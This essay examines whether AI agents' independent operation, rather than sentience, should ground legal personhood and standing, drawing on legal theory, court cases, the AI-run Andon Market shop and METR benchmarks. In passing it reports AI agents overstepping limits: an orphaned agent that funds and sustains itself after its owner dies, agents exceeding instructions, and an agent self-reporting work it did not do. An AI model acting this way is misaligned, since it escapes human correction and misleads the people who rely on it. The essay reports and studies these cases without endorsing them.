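# Independent operation as a ground for the legal standing of AI agents

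## What do legal personhood and standing mean, and what is an AI agent in law today?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions over many steps. An agent that restocks a warehouse might compare suppliers, send messages, place orders and pay for them without a person approving each step. Some lawyers, researchers and legislators argue that such a system should have its own legal status because it acts independently, whether or not it can feel anything.

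In 2017, before today's AI agents existed, the legal affairs committee of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The legal theorist Kurki recounts in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019) that the committee thought the status might fit cases where robots "make autonomous decisions or otherwise interact with third parties independently". This test requires a robot to act independently but not to have feelings.

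Late in 2026, Blycha, Myint and colleagues reported in *Law at the Speed of AI* that no AI system had legal personhood. The closest exception they found is the decentralised autonomous organisation, a body that runs partly through software on a blockchain. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands let such organisations become legal entities, but the status belongs to the organisation, not to its software.

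### Personhood as a bundle

Legal personhood is the status of holding rights, duties or powers in one's own name. A right is a claim that others must respect, a duty is something one owes, and a power is the ability to change a legal position by one's own act, such as selling a house. Lawyers call personhood a bundle because different persons hold different combinations of these rights, duties and powers.

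An adult of sound mind has the fullest set of legal rights and duties. She can own a house, sell it, marry, sue a neighbour and go to prison for fraud. A child can own the same house but cannot sell it alone. A parent or guardian exercises most legal powers for the child, and an adult usually brings the child's claims to court. A company can own the house, sell it, sue and owe tax, but it cannot marry or go to prison. It acts only through people whose conduct the law treats as the company's own.

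Lawyers call a human being a natural person and any other legal person, such as a company, a juristic person. There is no definitive list of who or what qualifies. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, the former US federal judge Forrest (2024) points out that American law has never had a single definition of "person", and that over two centuries it withheld rights from some humans while granting them to corporations. On that reading, a legislature could add a new kind of juristic person whenever it liked, and could give it very few rights and duties.

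Kurki is stricter, arguing that something can hold claims against others only if it matters for its own sake or administers a project that humans have set. On this account, a legislature that declared an idol a person would be giving rights to the idol's keeper. An AI agent that does not matter for its own sake could still qualify by administering a human project, such as a foundation whose founder wanted an old manuscript preserved. The two writers disagree about how free a legislature is to decide what counts as a person, but neither account rules out legal personhood for AI agents.

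Kurki also distinguishes two features of a legal person that matter for software: how far its assets and debts are separate from someone else's, and whether it can use its legal powers without supervision. A teenager's savings are separate from her father's, so his creditors cannot take them, but he can control how she spends them. An investment bank's trading software buys and sells faster than any human could follow, mostly without intervention, but it has no funds of its own and every trade it makes is the bank's. The software operates far more independently than the teenager, yet in law it has neither separate assets nor legal powers that anyone could supervise. Acting alone does not by itself produce any legal status, and anyone who thinks it should has to argue for changing the law.

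### Four things that come apart

Writers on AI status often fail to distinguish between being a legal person, being open to lawsuits, having standing to sue, and deserving moral concern. An entity can have any one of these without having all the others.

The law can impose burdens on an entity without giving it rights. Admiralty courts, for example, hear claims against ships, which own nothing and can demand nothing. A much darker example is slavery in the American South before the Civil War, where courts held enslaved people criminally responsible although the law otherwise classed them as property. Kurki calls a status that consists only of burdens "purely onerous" and thinks lawmakers could apply one to an AI agent. They could, for example, provide for disabling an agent that broke the law. Even without fear, an agent would have a reason to avoid the prohibited conduct if it pursued a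 goal and could work out that being disabled would defeat that goal. Fines and damages are harder to apply, because the agent must own something to pay them with. Letting a victim sue an agent therefore does the victim little good unless another rule gives the agent assets.

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court, and a legal person can lack it. In the US federal courts, a claimant has to show that she suffered a concrete injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order could remedy it. A citizen who merely disapproves of how the government spends its money will normally fail that test, even though she is a legal person. American courts have also had to consider standing for animals, which are not legal persons. If a statute made an AI agent a legal person, a court would still have to decide in each case whether the agent had suffered an injury.

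Legal personhood is also distinct from moral concern. Kurki imagines a country where people come to believe that household robots feel pain, and the legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act against gratuitous cruelty to them. The robots would then have legal protection, and on some theories rights, but they would still be property, as animals are under cruelty laws. Kurki would count them as persons only after a much larger change, in which nobody could own a robot any longer and prosecutors could treat an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide. Companies, by contrast, have long been legal persons, though nobody supposes that they suffer.

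### Independent operation and sentience

Sentience, in the narrow sense, is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, and this capacity is the usual ground for moral concern. The word is also used in other ways. Forrest, for example, applies it to an AI that can solve unfamiliar problems and is aware of itself and its place in the world. A system might meet that description without feeling anything.

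Independent operation means deciding and acting over time without routine human direction, which comes close to what engineers mean by an AI agent. Blycha and colleagues describe an agent as a system that can plan and act independently, runs without step-by-step human control, and works toward a goal with minimal human intervention. A system could meet all three conditions without feeling anything. They distinguish agents from older automation, which followed a fixed path, because an agent uses a model trained on data to generate its plan as it goes. This also makes its behaviour harder to predict.

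The word "agent" causes confusion here because it already had a legal meaning. In law, an agent is somebody with authority to act for another, the principal, and within that authority the agent's signature binds the principal. The authority may be express, inferred by a court from the circumstances, or merely apparent, where the principal's own words or conduct led an outsider to rely on it. An AI agent does things for a principal in the everyday sense, but the engineering definition does not require it to be a legal person or to hold legal authority. Kurki finds the word so ambiguous that the chapter uses "representative" instead.

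### How the law treats an AI agent now

A legal system could treat an AI agent as a tool, a representative or a person, and the choice affects who bears the loss from a bad contract. Suppose a purchasing agent agrees to a contract that its owner would have refused. If the agent is a tool, the contract binds the owner, who can at most try to recover the loss from the software's designer. If it is a representative, the owner may escape the contract by showing that the agent exceeded its authority, so the other party bears some of the risk. If it is a person contracting for itself, the other party can recover only from what the agent owns.

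Current law mostly treats AI agents as tools. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, provides that programs can form a contract between their users even if no human knew of or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise upholds contracts made by "electronic agents", as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The 1999 act defines an electronic agent as a program used to act or respond without review by an individual, so it already covers a modest form of independent operation and still treats the user as the contracting party. The act's official comment describes such a program as a tool of the person using it, but leaves courts room to reconsider if programs come to act autonomously rather than just automatically.

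Courts have kept to the same position even in difficult cases. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that algorithms had made at around 250 times the market rate, with no human involved at the time. The exchange reversed the trades, and the court held that it had no right to. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. Blycha and colleagues read the dissent as saying that attributing a programmer's intention to an algorithm is a fiction, and one that becomes less plausible the further the software departs from what its operator had in mind. That seems right, and it shows that courts may need a better way to judge what an algorithm's user should answer for. It does not show that the algorithm should answer for itself.

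The clearest ruling on that last possibility is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, a traveller could claim the reduced bereavement fare retroactively, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, which barred claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for the two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused the refund, although one of its staff admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

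Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was, in effect, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He answered that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that the company was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline had to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

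The case is a weak precedent. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and nobody gave evidence about what sort of software the chatbot was. The chatbot answered questions rather than carrying out a task over many steps. But the reason for the decision matters for agents that do more. Air Canada lost because it had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate. Rivers did not hold that a company is automatically liable for whatever its software produces, so a firm whose agent did something truly surprising might reply that no amount of care would have prevented it. Blycha and colleagues think this reply should fail. They argue that a firm need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about, and that after so many published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, any firm that deploys one ought to expect more. They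 are promoting a registry for AI agents and have an interest in stressing the danger, but on this point they rely on ordinary negligence law.

In larger disputes, claimants also look for a legal person behind the software. In 2024 a federal court in California let a claim proceed on the theory that the company Workday, rather than its AI tools for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving the company's AI agents.

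The computer scientist Stephen Thaler has asked patent and copyright offices around the world to name an AI system as inventor or author. A US appeals court in 2022 (ruling summarised in Foley & Lardner, 2022) and the UK Supreme Court in 2023 held that an inventor must be a natural person, while South Africa granted a patent naming Thaler's system. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit held that copyright requires a human author, and *The Final Word?* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal in March 2026. An appeal in India is still open, with a hearing due in March 2027, according to *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* (Thyagarajan).

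The defeats settle little about whether an AI agent should have legal status. Forrest observed that the earlier American copyright disputes depended on the wording of the statute, not on the legal status of AI. The D.C. Circuit reasoned in part that copyright belongs to an author from the moment of creation and that a machine cannot own property. Similarly, the Indian registrar reasoned that Thaler's system was not a "natural or juristic person recognised in law". Both started from the machine's lack of status because their job was to apply existing law. Legislatures decide whether to change that law, and a draft bill in Delaware would go partway by creating a type of company that an AI agent manages.

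For now, a person with a grievance against an AI agent has to find the human or company behind it. This suits cases like Moffatt's, where the airline was easy to find and could pay. It will suit fewer cases if agents run for months on general instructions, for users who are hard to trace or have no money. Should an agent that acts without routine human direction have its own legal status? If it did, who would pay for the harm it caused, and who would take more care to prevent it?

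## Why might independent operation, and not sentience, decide legal status?

People who would give AI agents legal status for operating independently rely on three claims: the law has long recognised persons that are not sentient; a court can check what a machine did, but nobody can verify whether it is sentient; and agents that act without direction will sometimes cause harm for which nobody is liable. Few writers rely equally on all three, and even together the claims do not establish that independent operation should give an agent legal status.

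### The three claims

Companies are the familiar example of legal persons without feelings, but there are others. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) points out that the statute recognised the river as a living whole and an ancestor of the local Māori people, without claiming that it was conscious. This recognition helped two legal traditions govern the river together. The idea is also old. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), which opposes legal personhood for AI, notes that tradition credits Pope Innocent IV's commentary of 1250 with the *persona ficta*, a fictional person that explained how a monastery could hold rights.

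Sentience has not guaranteed legal status either. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, recount that Roman law treated enslaved people as things an owner could sell and barred them from legal dealings, even though Roman jurists applied the word *persona* to all human beings. So sentience has been neither necessary nor sufficient for legal status. But this history does not single out independent operation as the deciding factor, since the Whanganui River has legal status and makes no decisions.

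The claim about verification has support even among critics of AI rights. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, expect scientists to keep improving their tests of AI systems, but argue that it will always take further interpretation to conclude that a test measures consciousness. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, starts from a similar uncertainty and argues that, because societies have to decide how to deal with AI systems anyway, they should build institutions that work whether or not the systems are conscious. Conduct looks like a better basis for such institutions, because an agent's orders, payments and messages leave records that a judge can read. But a property can be easy to check and still be irrelevant to legal status. An agent's electricity use, for example, is easy to measure but gives no reason to let the agent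 own land.

The possibility of harm makes the argument urgent. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that finds its own funding and pays for its own servers. It keeps running after its owner dies, and years later it causes damage. If volunteers around the world wrote its code, the victim may not find a developer to sue either. This creates an accountability gap, in which nobody can find a person who is both liable for the harm and able to pay.

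Brensing also sees such gaps in more ordinary cases, such as accidents involving self-driving cars and the "flash crash" of 2010, which Brensing attributes to interactions between trading algorithms that no human had intended. These examples are weaker because a self-driving car has a manufacturer and usually an owner, and a trading firm can be identified and has some capital. Judges may struggle to decide which of them should pay, but a legislature can settle that by choosing one. With the orphaned agent, there may be no one for the legislature to choose.

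### How the argument developed

Legal scholars began to study the subject seriously in the 1980s, mostly considering one right at a time. Novelli and colleagues describe a 1981 article by Butler on whether a computer could be an author under copyright law. They also describe two more ambitious articles by Willick, from 1983 and 1985, on whether computers might become persons under the US Constitution. Willick suggested a "partial personality" that would apply for only some legal purposes.

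Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) is still the usual starting point. Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit, and whether it could claim constitutional rights. Siraganian (2026), who argues against AI personhood in *Tool or Colleague?*, traces part of Solum's reasoning to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Taking this stance means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, as people do when they play chess against a computer. Solum thought people might have good practical reasons to treat AIs this way in daily life, and that judges and juries might even give up their presumption against constitutional personhood if AIs with "symptoms of complex intentionality" became common.

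If an AI's behaviour is treated as a symptom, it counts because it suggests a mind, not because behaviour is enough on its own. Solum also rejected the comparison with companies, because a company seemed to depend on the rights and property of humans.

In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Chopra and White proposed treating programs as agents in the legal sense, with duties to a principal, wherever the intentional stance was the best way to interpret and predict what the programs did. They also argued that because the law already grants full personhood to children and corporations, there was "nothing to prevent" lawmakers from extending it to artificial agents. Refusing it to an autonomous agent, they wrote, would be at best "a chauvinistic preservation of a special status for biological creatures like us".

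That there is "nothing to prevent" lawmakers from giving AI agents legal status shows only that they may do so. The charge of chauvinism is meant to show that they should, but chauvinism wrongs somebody, and it is hard to see who is wronged if the agent has no experiences. Anyone who makes this charge must either appeal to sentience after all or give some other reason why the agent matters for its own sake.

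The European Parliament's resolution on robotics, adopted on 16 February 2017, also joins a question about what robots are to a proposal about compensation. Its preamble states that the autonomy of robots "raises the question of their nature", which suggests that lawmakers must answer that question first. The proposal is a status of "electronic persons", one of the legal solutions the resolution asks the European Commission to consider, and its merits don't depend on the nature of robots.

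Hundreds of experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter against electronic personhood on technical, ethical and legal grounds. They called legal personality for a robot inappropriate "whatever the legal status model". According to Siraganian, later EU proposals dropped the idea.

Later writers mostly stopped arguing from the nature of robots and kept the argument about compensation. Brensing summarises a 2023 article by Novelli as making the functionalist case that lawmakers could give AI systems a limited personhood, for defined purposes, to distribute liability among the many people and organisations involved in a complex system. With Floridi and Sartor, Novelli has since set out the distinction this case depends on, between non-instrumental and instrumental reasons for legal status. A non-instrumental reason is that the AI deserves the status because of what it is, for example because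 it can reason or suffer. An instrumental reason, the kind functionalists offer, is that the status would benefit people, such as those who rely on AI in business.

Leibo and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, offer the most general version of the view. They treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that a community attaches to something it can address. The bundle includes the entity's responsibilities to others and its rights, which are obligations that others owe to it. To be addressable, an entity must be something others can identify, communicate with and subject to consequences. A person has a body, a name and identity papers, and a company has a registration and an office. An AI agent would need something equivalent, perhaps an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity.

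A legislature could then give AIs in different roles different bundles of rights and duties. Leibo and colleagues sketch a "Chartered Autonomous Entity" with rights to continue existing, own property and make contracts. In return, it would have to keep to its mandate, operate transparently, avoid harm to wider systems and maintain itself. A temporary version would have no right to continue existing and would have to delete itself under specified conditions. Neither version would have a vote. Leibo and colleagues also imagine a "digital elder", an AI that has kept a community's history and advised its leaders for generations. People might want to protect such an AI from deletion because of its place in their lives, much as the Whanganui statute protects an ancestor.

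Brensing's proposal is narrower. An AI system would operate through a fixed-purpose company owned by a human-controlled holding company. The operating company could hold assets, make contracts and appear in court, and the holding company would carry ultimate human liability. Brensing calls this "legal personhood as functional instrument" and reports that a pilot using limited companies in the EU is under development. The legal person in this design is the company, not the software. Humans would also still control the structure, although Brensing proposes it because human control over AI systems may become a formality.

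### The missing premise

The argument as its holders present it comes to roughly this:

1. An entity does not need to be sentient to have a legal status.
2. Some AI agents operate independently, and courts can check this more easily than they can check sentience.
3. Such agents can cause harm for which no existing person answers.
4. So lawmakers should give such agents a legal status.

The conclusion does not follow from these three steps. The first removes an objection, and the second identifies a convenient test. The third describes a problem that lawmakers could address in other ways, for example by forbidding anyone to run an agent without a named owner and insurance. The argument needs a further premise, roughly that lawmakers should give an entity a legal status when it can hold the rights or duties in question and when assigning them to it would serve people better than assigning them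 to an existing legal person.

Independent operation helps with the first half of that premise. An agent that keeps track of its situation and revises its plans can receive an order and comply with it, which a river cannot do. Even here, it helps only modestly. According to Leibo and colleagues, an entity becomes addressable largely through names and registers, and companies are addressable in this way without any faculties of their own.

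The usefulness of making an agent a legal person can vary while its independence stays the same. Suppose a large retailer runs a purchasing agent for months without reviewing its orders, and the agent cheats a supplier. The supplier can already sue the retailer, which has money. Making the agent a legal person wouldn't help the supplier, and might give the retailer an excuse not to pay.

Now suppose somebody writes a crude trading script with fixed rules, loads it with cryptocurrency and disappears. The script barely counts as independent, since it never chooses among plans. Yet anybody it harmed would want a rule that let a court treat the funds as the script's own and seize them. In these two cases, the need for a new status depends on whether the victim can find an owner who can pay. Independence makes missing owners more likely and their absence more dangerous, because a capable agent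 can keep itself running and find new ways to do damage. Independence therefore contributes to the problem, but that alone doesn't justify creating a legal person to solve it.

Leibo and colleagues could accept most of this. They deny that any list of properties makes an AI a person, and they reject both consciousness and rational autonomy as foundations for personhood. They observe that New Zealand made a river a legal person even though a river cannot give informed consent to a dam. Their argument against looking for the essence of personhood in feeling therefore counts equally against looking for it in independent action. In their theory, the most developed functionalist one, communities should confer a status where it solves a problem. Independence matters only because independent agents happen to create problems that a status can solve.

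The argument could rest on a goal other than compensating victims. *Can AI Agents have Rights?* (Su and Teo, 2026) also separates AI rights from sentience and consciousness, but one of its arguments presents such rights as a counterweight to the concentration of corporate power over AI systems. That goal might justify quite different rights.

The best attempt to argue from autonomy without appealing to usefulness is *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026). It starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a person is anyone with two "moral powers". The first, the capacity for a sense of justice, is roughly the ability to understand and act on fair terms of cooperation. The second, the capacity for a conception of the good, is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. *Artificial Persons* argues that neither power requires sentience,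 so a system that felt nothing could in principle have both. A system with both would have valid claims of its own, whether or not anyone else benefited from recognising them.

This would supply the non-instrumental reason that the charge of chauvinism needed, but it does not support a status for today's AI agents. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar distinguish the two powers from mere self-direction, which is the ability to select among actions, adjust plans and pursue goals without continuous guidance. Current agents already have a good deal of self-direction. They cite Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which in testing found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in all major operating systems and web browsers, almost always with no human guidance after an initial prompt. They still think that no current agent has the capacities for personhood, and that future systems will probably acquire them only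 if developers deliberately build them in. The powers also have to persist over something like a whole life, so a model instance that ran for a few minutes might be sentient without being a person.

"Autonomy" can mean either self-direction or having the moral powers, and the argument for legal status is appealing partly because the word's meaning shifts between the two. Self-direction, which is common among AI agents, creates no claim to be treated as a person. The moral powers might create one, but agents do not have them yet.

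Another reply to the Rawlsian argument is that Rawls's account of the person must be wrong, because it is absurd that a system with no inner life could be a fellow citizen. Lazar briefly defended the view that Rawls's account is wrong in earlier work. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar now prefer to accept artificial persons in principle. They would not give them the same rights as human beings, because artificial persons would differ so much from human beings in how they continue to exist and why they cooperate.

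Siraganian argues that many recent advocates of AI personhood derive an obligation from a fact, inferring how the law must treat software from how people already interact with it. One example is a theory by Beckers and Teubner, in which attributing an action to an algorithm "constitutes it as a person". The essay contrasts these writers with the lawyer Christopher Stone, who argued in 1972 that trees and rivers should have standing and was open about choosing a legal device to promote an environmental value.

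This criticism applies to anyone who argues directly from "people deal with it as an actor" to "the law must recognise it". It applies less to Leibo and colleagues or Brensing, who say what they want the status to achieve. They are closer to Stone, though their aims differ from his.

### The case for requiring consciousness

Hoel and Aguirre give the fullest reply in defence of consciousness as the criterion for legal status. Hoel works at Bicameral Labs and Aguirre at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They divide legal personhood according to the reason for granting it. Natural persons have rights because of what they are, and nobody may take those rights away, while juristic persons have rights because this is convenient for society. Hoel and Aguirre then ask whether an AI could qualify as either kind of person.

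For the natural route, they require consciousness that is unified, lasts over time, and includes states that feel distinctly good or bad. They derive this from the human case. On their account, human beings are natural persons because each is a rational and intelligent being and an enduring subject of experiences, some happy and some painful. Protection from torture makes sense for a being that can suffer, and protection from arbitrary imprisonment for one whose life continues through the years it would lose. An AI would have to meet the same condition to have rights for the same reason as a human being.

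One argument against basing AI agents' legal status on sentience is that current artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture, though artificial consciousness cannot be ruled out. Even if the leading systems did have experiences, the argument goes, these would not be the right kind to ground personhood, because a person is one continuing subject, whereas these systems increasingly work as swarms. If a thousand copies of a model work on a task for an hour and then stop, it is hard to say which of them would hold a right to life, or for how long.

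This is a good argument against anyone who thinks intelligence alone entitles an AI to human rights. The requirement for an enduring subject is particularly useful because it would still matter if scientists one day agreed that some AI systems had brief experiences. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would dispute the starting point, since they think what people owe one another depends on reasoning and pursuing a view of the good, not on qualities humans share with animals such as shrimp. But they also require persistence and agree that current agents fall short.

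The argument applies much less to functionalism. Brensing does not ask for inalienable rights, and the Chartered Autonomous Entity would not have them either. These proposals are for juristic persons, which Hoel and Aguirre agree need not be conscious. Their objection to juristic personhood for AI therefore rests on a prediction that almost any rights for AI would lead to more, until human beings had lost control.

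A companion article, *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026), gives reasons to expect AI to be worse than companies in this respect. People find it far easier to see an AI as human, and an AI can argue for its own rights. Companies have also accumulated many person-like rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections in the United States, and Hoel says an AI running a company would inherit them all. Strictly, the rights would still belong to the company, as they do when a human manages it, but in practice the difference would be small if nobody else directed the company.

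Hoel (2026) also addresses the problem of verification in *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI*, which proposes building AI systems with as little potential for consciousness as possible, so that no current or future theory would predict that they are conscious. Lawmakers could then deny them personhood without worrying that they had made a terrible mistake. The plan can't guarantee this for future theories, since nobody knows what those theories will count as evidence. Even if the plan worked, it wouldn't answer the functionalist argument, because an agent that certainly felt nothing could still outlive its owner and leave its victims with nobody to sue.

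Siraganian's case against personhood concerns language more than consciousness. Words such as "decide", "learn" and "want" come from human life, and people who apply them to software tend to assume that it has a mind. The essay's main example is Ai-Da, a humanoid robot with cameras, a mechanical arm and some algorithms. Its promoters describe it as a performance artist and exhibit its "self-portraits", a term that assumes the robot has a self.

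Siraganian also warns against treating a program's surprising output as evidence of a will. Output may be unpredictable because the program is complicated or contains some randomness. This is a fair warning about the phrase "independent operation", which can seem to credit the software with a will. But a functionalist can make the point without mental terms, by saying that the program carried out a transaction no human had reviewed and somebody lost money.

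Two of the essay's other arguments are less persuasive. One focuses on the everyday failures of ChatGPT and Siri, which are weak evidence about agents that can break into operating systems on a single instruction. The essay also endorses the philosopher Mary Midgley's remark that nobody can treat something as both a tool and a colleague. That may be true of attitudes, but the law often combines the two roles. For example, a ship is its owner's property and can also be the defendant in a lawsuit.

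### The functionalists' answer

Leibo and colleagues reply that consciousness is the wrong test for responsibility. They imagine a man who trains an AI on his letters and recordings and names it in his will as the executor of his estate. His relatives would want to know whether it is faithful to his values, resists manipulation and can manage the assets competently. Whether it consciously forms intentions would not affect how well it did the job. There might still be good reasons to involve a human, for instance to sign off and take responsibility, but those reasons concern safeguards, not whether the AI is conscious.

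They add that people appeal to consciousness inconsistently. When somebody argues for rights, the possibility of suffering is enough to start a debate, but when somebody proposes responsibilities, opponents demand proof of consciousness that nobody could supply. This inconsistency is less damaging than it looks, because the two arguments often come from different people. One person could also reasonably hold both views, since ignoring real suffering and blaming a mindless machine are different mistakes with different consequences.

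Brensing's answer relies on the distinction between legal personhood and moral concern. A legislature could give an AI some legal rights and duties without saying whether it has feelings, and could later take those rights and duties away.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) also argues that states create companies and can dissolve them by legal process, whereas they recognise the basic rights of human beings but do not create them. A government could therefore still shut down an AI-run company that counted as an "AI person", so its legal status need not be permanent.

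Granting AI agents only a small set of rights does not fully answer Hoel's prediction that their legal status would grow. Leibo and colleagues say that people who fear opening Pandora's box assume any recognition must lead to equality with humans, when the law can grant rights in small, separate bundles. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* likewise contrasts the "thin" personhood of companies and rivers, mainly the ability to own property, contract and sue, with the "thick" personhood of citizens, who can also vote and speak freely. Leibo and colleagues are right about what the law can do, but Hoel's prediction is about what lawmakers and judges will do under pressure, and American companies gained rights beyond thin personhood. A functionalist who relies on small bundles therefore needs a reason to expect them to stay small.

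Another difficulty with usefulness is that a legal status can benefit some people at the expense of others. Two years before the article with Naaman, Pasquale and co-authors (2024) argued in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that corporate rights are a better analogy for robot rights than human rights are, and that the main effect of corporate rights has been to strengthen capital against workers, consumers and voters. They expect robot rights to protect the companies behind the machines from legal accountability. Even if one doesn't accept their whole account of corporate history, the problem remains. If an agent with few assets is the only party its victims can sue, its owner benefits at their expense and can truthfully call the arrangement useful.

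The premise about usefulness therefore needs to specify who benefits, and compared with what. Existing law gives a victim of the retailer's purchasing agent a defendant who can pay, but it may not do so for a victim of the orphaned agent, which is where the functionalist case is strongest. A statute limited to orphaned agents would need to define a missing owner more carefully than independence.

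Most proposals would cover AI agents simply because they act on their own. Lawmakers who adopted one would have to say how much independence is enough. Novelli and colleagues point out that the answer depends on how demanding the chosen concept is. For example, some AI systems are already rational if rationality means elementary planning or recognising patterns, but they may not be if it means more than that.

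## How could a court or registry tell that an agent operates independently?

Before lawmakers can say how much independence is enough, they have to say what they are counting. "Operating independently" covers at least five things, and an agent can have some without the others:

1. Acting without supervision: the agent takes steps that no human approves beforehand or watches at the time.
2. Setting subgoals: given a broad aim, the agent works out for itself what to do along the way.
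3. Holding and spending resources: the agent can pay for things, and might have funds that no person controls.
4. Persisting over time: the agent carries on for weeks or months and keeps track of what it did earlier.
5. Surviving its owner's withdrawal: the agent would keep running if its owner stopped paying, lost interest or died.

A court would look for signs of independence after somebody had suffered a loss, and could order the other side to produce its records. A registry would have a harder job because it would have to predict an agent's behaviour from whatever the developer filed. Delaware officials may need an answer, since the draft bill that Quinn (2026) describes in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* would let AI agents serve as the legally recognised managers of companies.

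### Luna and the five components

An AI agent named Luna runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. The startup Andon Labs set it up to find out how much of a retail business an AI can manage. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the company signed a three-year lease on the premises and gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access. It told Luna to open a shop there and run it profitably.

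The best evidence of Luna's independence is that it sets its own subgoals. It designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist, hired the staff and chose the stock, including candles that nobody had told it to sell. A court could establish this by comparing the original instruction with Luna's emails and orders. The court should be more cautious about what an agent writes about itself. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice from the shop's thirteenth day, lists consignment deals, ties with local artists and a new book club, but a model can write a confident account of work that somebody else did.

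It is less clear whether Luna acts without supervision. In August 2026 it became known as the first AI to fire a human, and KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) credits Luna with the decision. In the conversation logs that Stan describes, Luna played a smaller part. It had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, while one worker came in late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. Eventually Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways, and humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Whether a judge would find that Luna fired the worker depends on which of these steps the judge counted as the decision.

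Luna can spend money but doesn't own any. Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employs the workers, whose pay is guaranteed. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." An agent that controls assets may also fail to keep them. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs earlier helped set up an AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt. Reporters had talked it into giving away its whole inventory, so anyone whose only claim was against that stock would have got nothing.

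As for persistence, the shop has traded for months under the name of one manager, Luna. But Luna forgot a rule it had written, and its underlying model has changed. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, and by December a screen in the shop listed Claude Fable 5.2.

Nobody has tested whether Luna would keep operating if its owner withdrew, but it almost certainly would not. The landlord's and workers' contracts are with Andon Labs, and Luna would stop if the company cancelled the card and stopped paying for the model. Luna also could not easily cover its own costs. Stan reported in August that the shop had never made a profit, and a September headline described it as losing money fast.

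A legislature that required only the setting of subgoals would count Luna as independent, but one that required all five components would not. Averaging the components into a single autonomy score would be worse than either rule, because they matter for different reasons. An agent that picks its own stock may surprise people, but anyone it harms can still sue its owner. It becomes hard to hold anyone accountable mainly when an agent keeps running after its owner stops being involved, and this is where Luna is weakest.

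### What the benchmarks measure

The best-known measurements of what AI agents can do alone come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models many tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled human. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

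A 27-hour horizon measures work by how long it would take a human. The model may need far fewer hours, so the figure doesn't mean that it can run unsupervised for 27 hours. The figure is relevant to supervision and subgoals, since a model can't finish more than three days' worth of work alone without choosing many intermediate steps. A court can't use it to tell whether an agent controls money, remembers last month or would outlast its owner.

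Even for those two components, the horizon would make a poor legal threshold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but the horizons themselves do. If the people who timed the tasks were systematically faster or slower than typical, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. If a statute counted an agent as independent once its model's horizon passed 24 hours, a model measured at 27 hours would qualify, but a shift of that size could put its horizon anywhere from about 12 hours to 62. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example from before METR added its longest tasks, in which a model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

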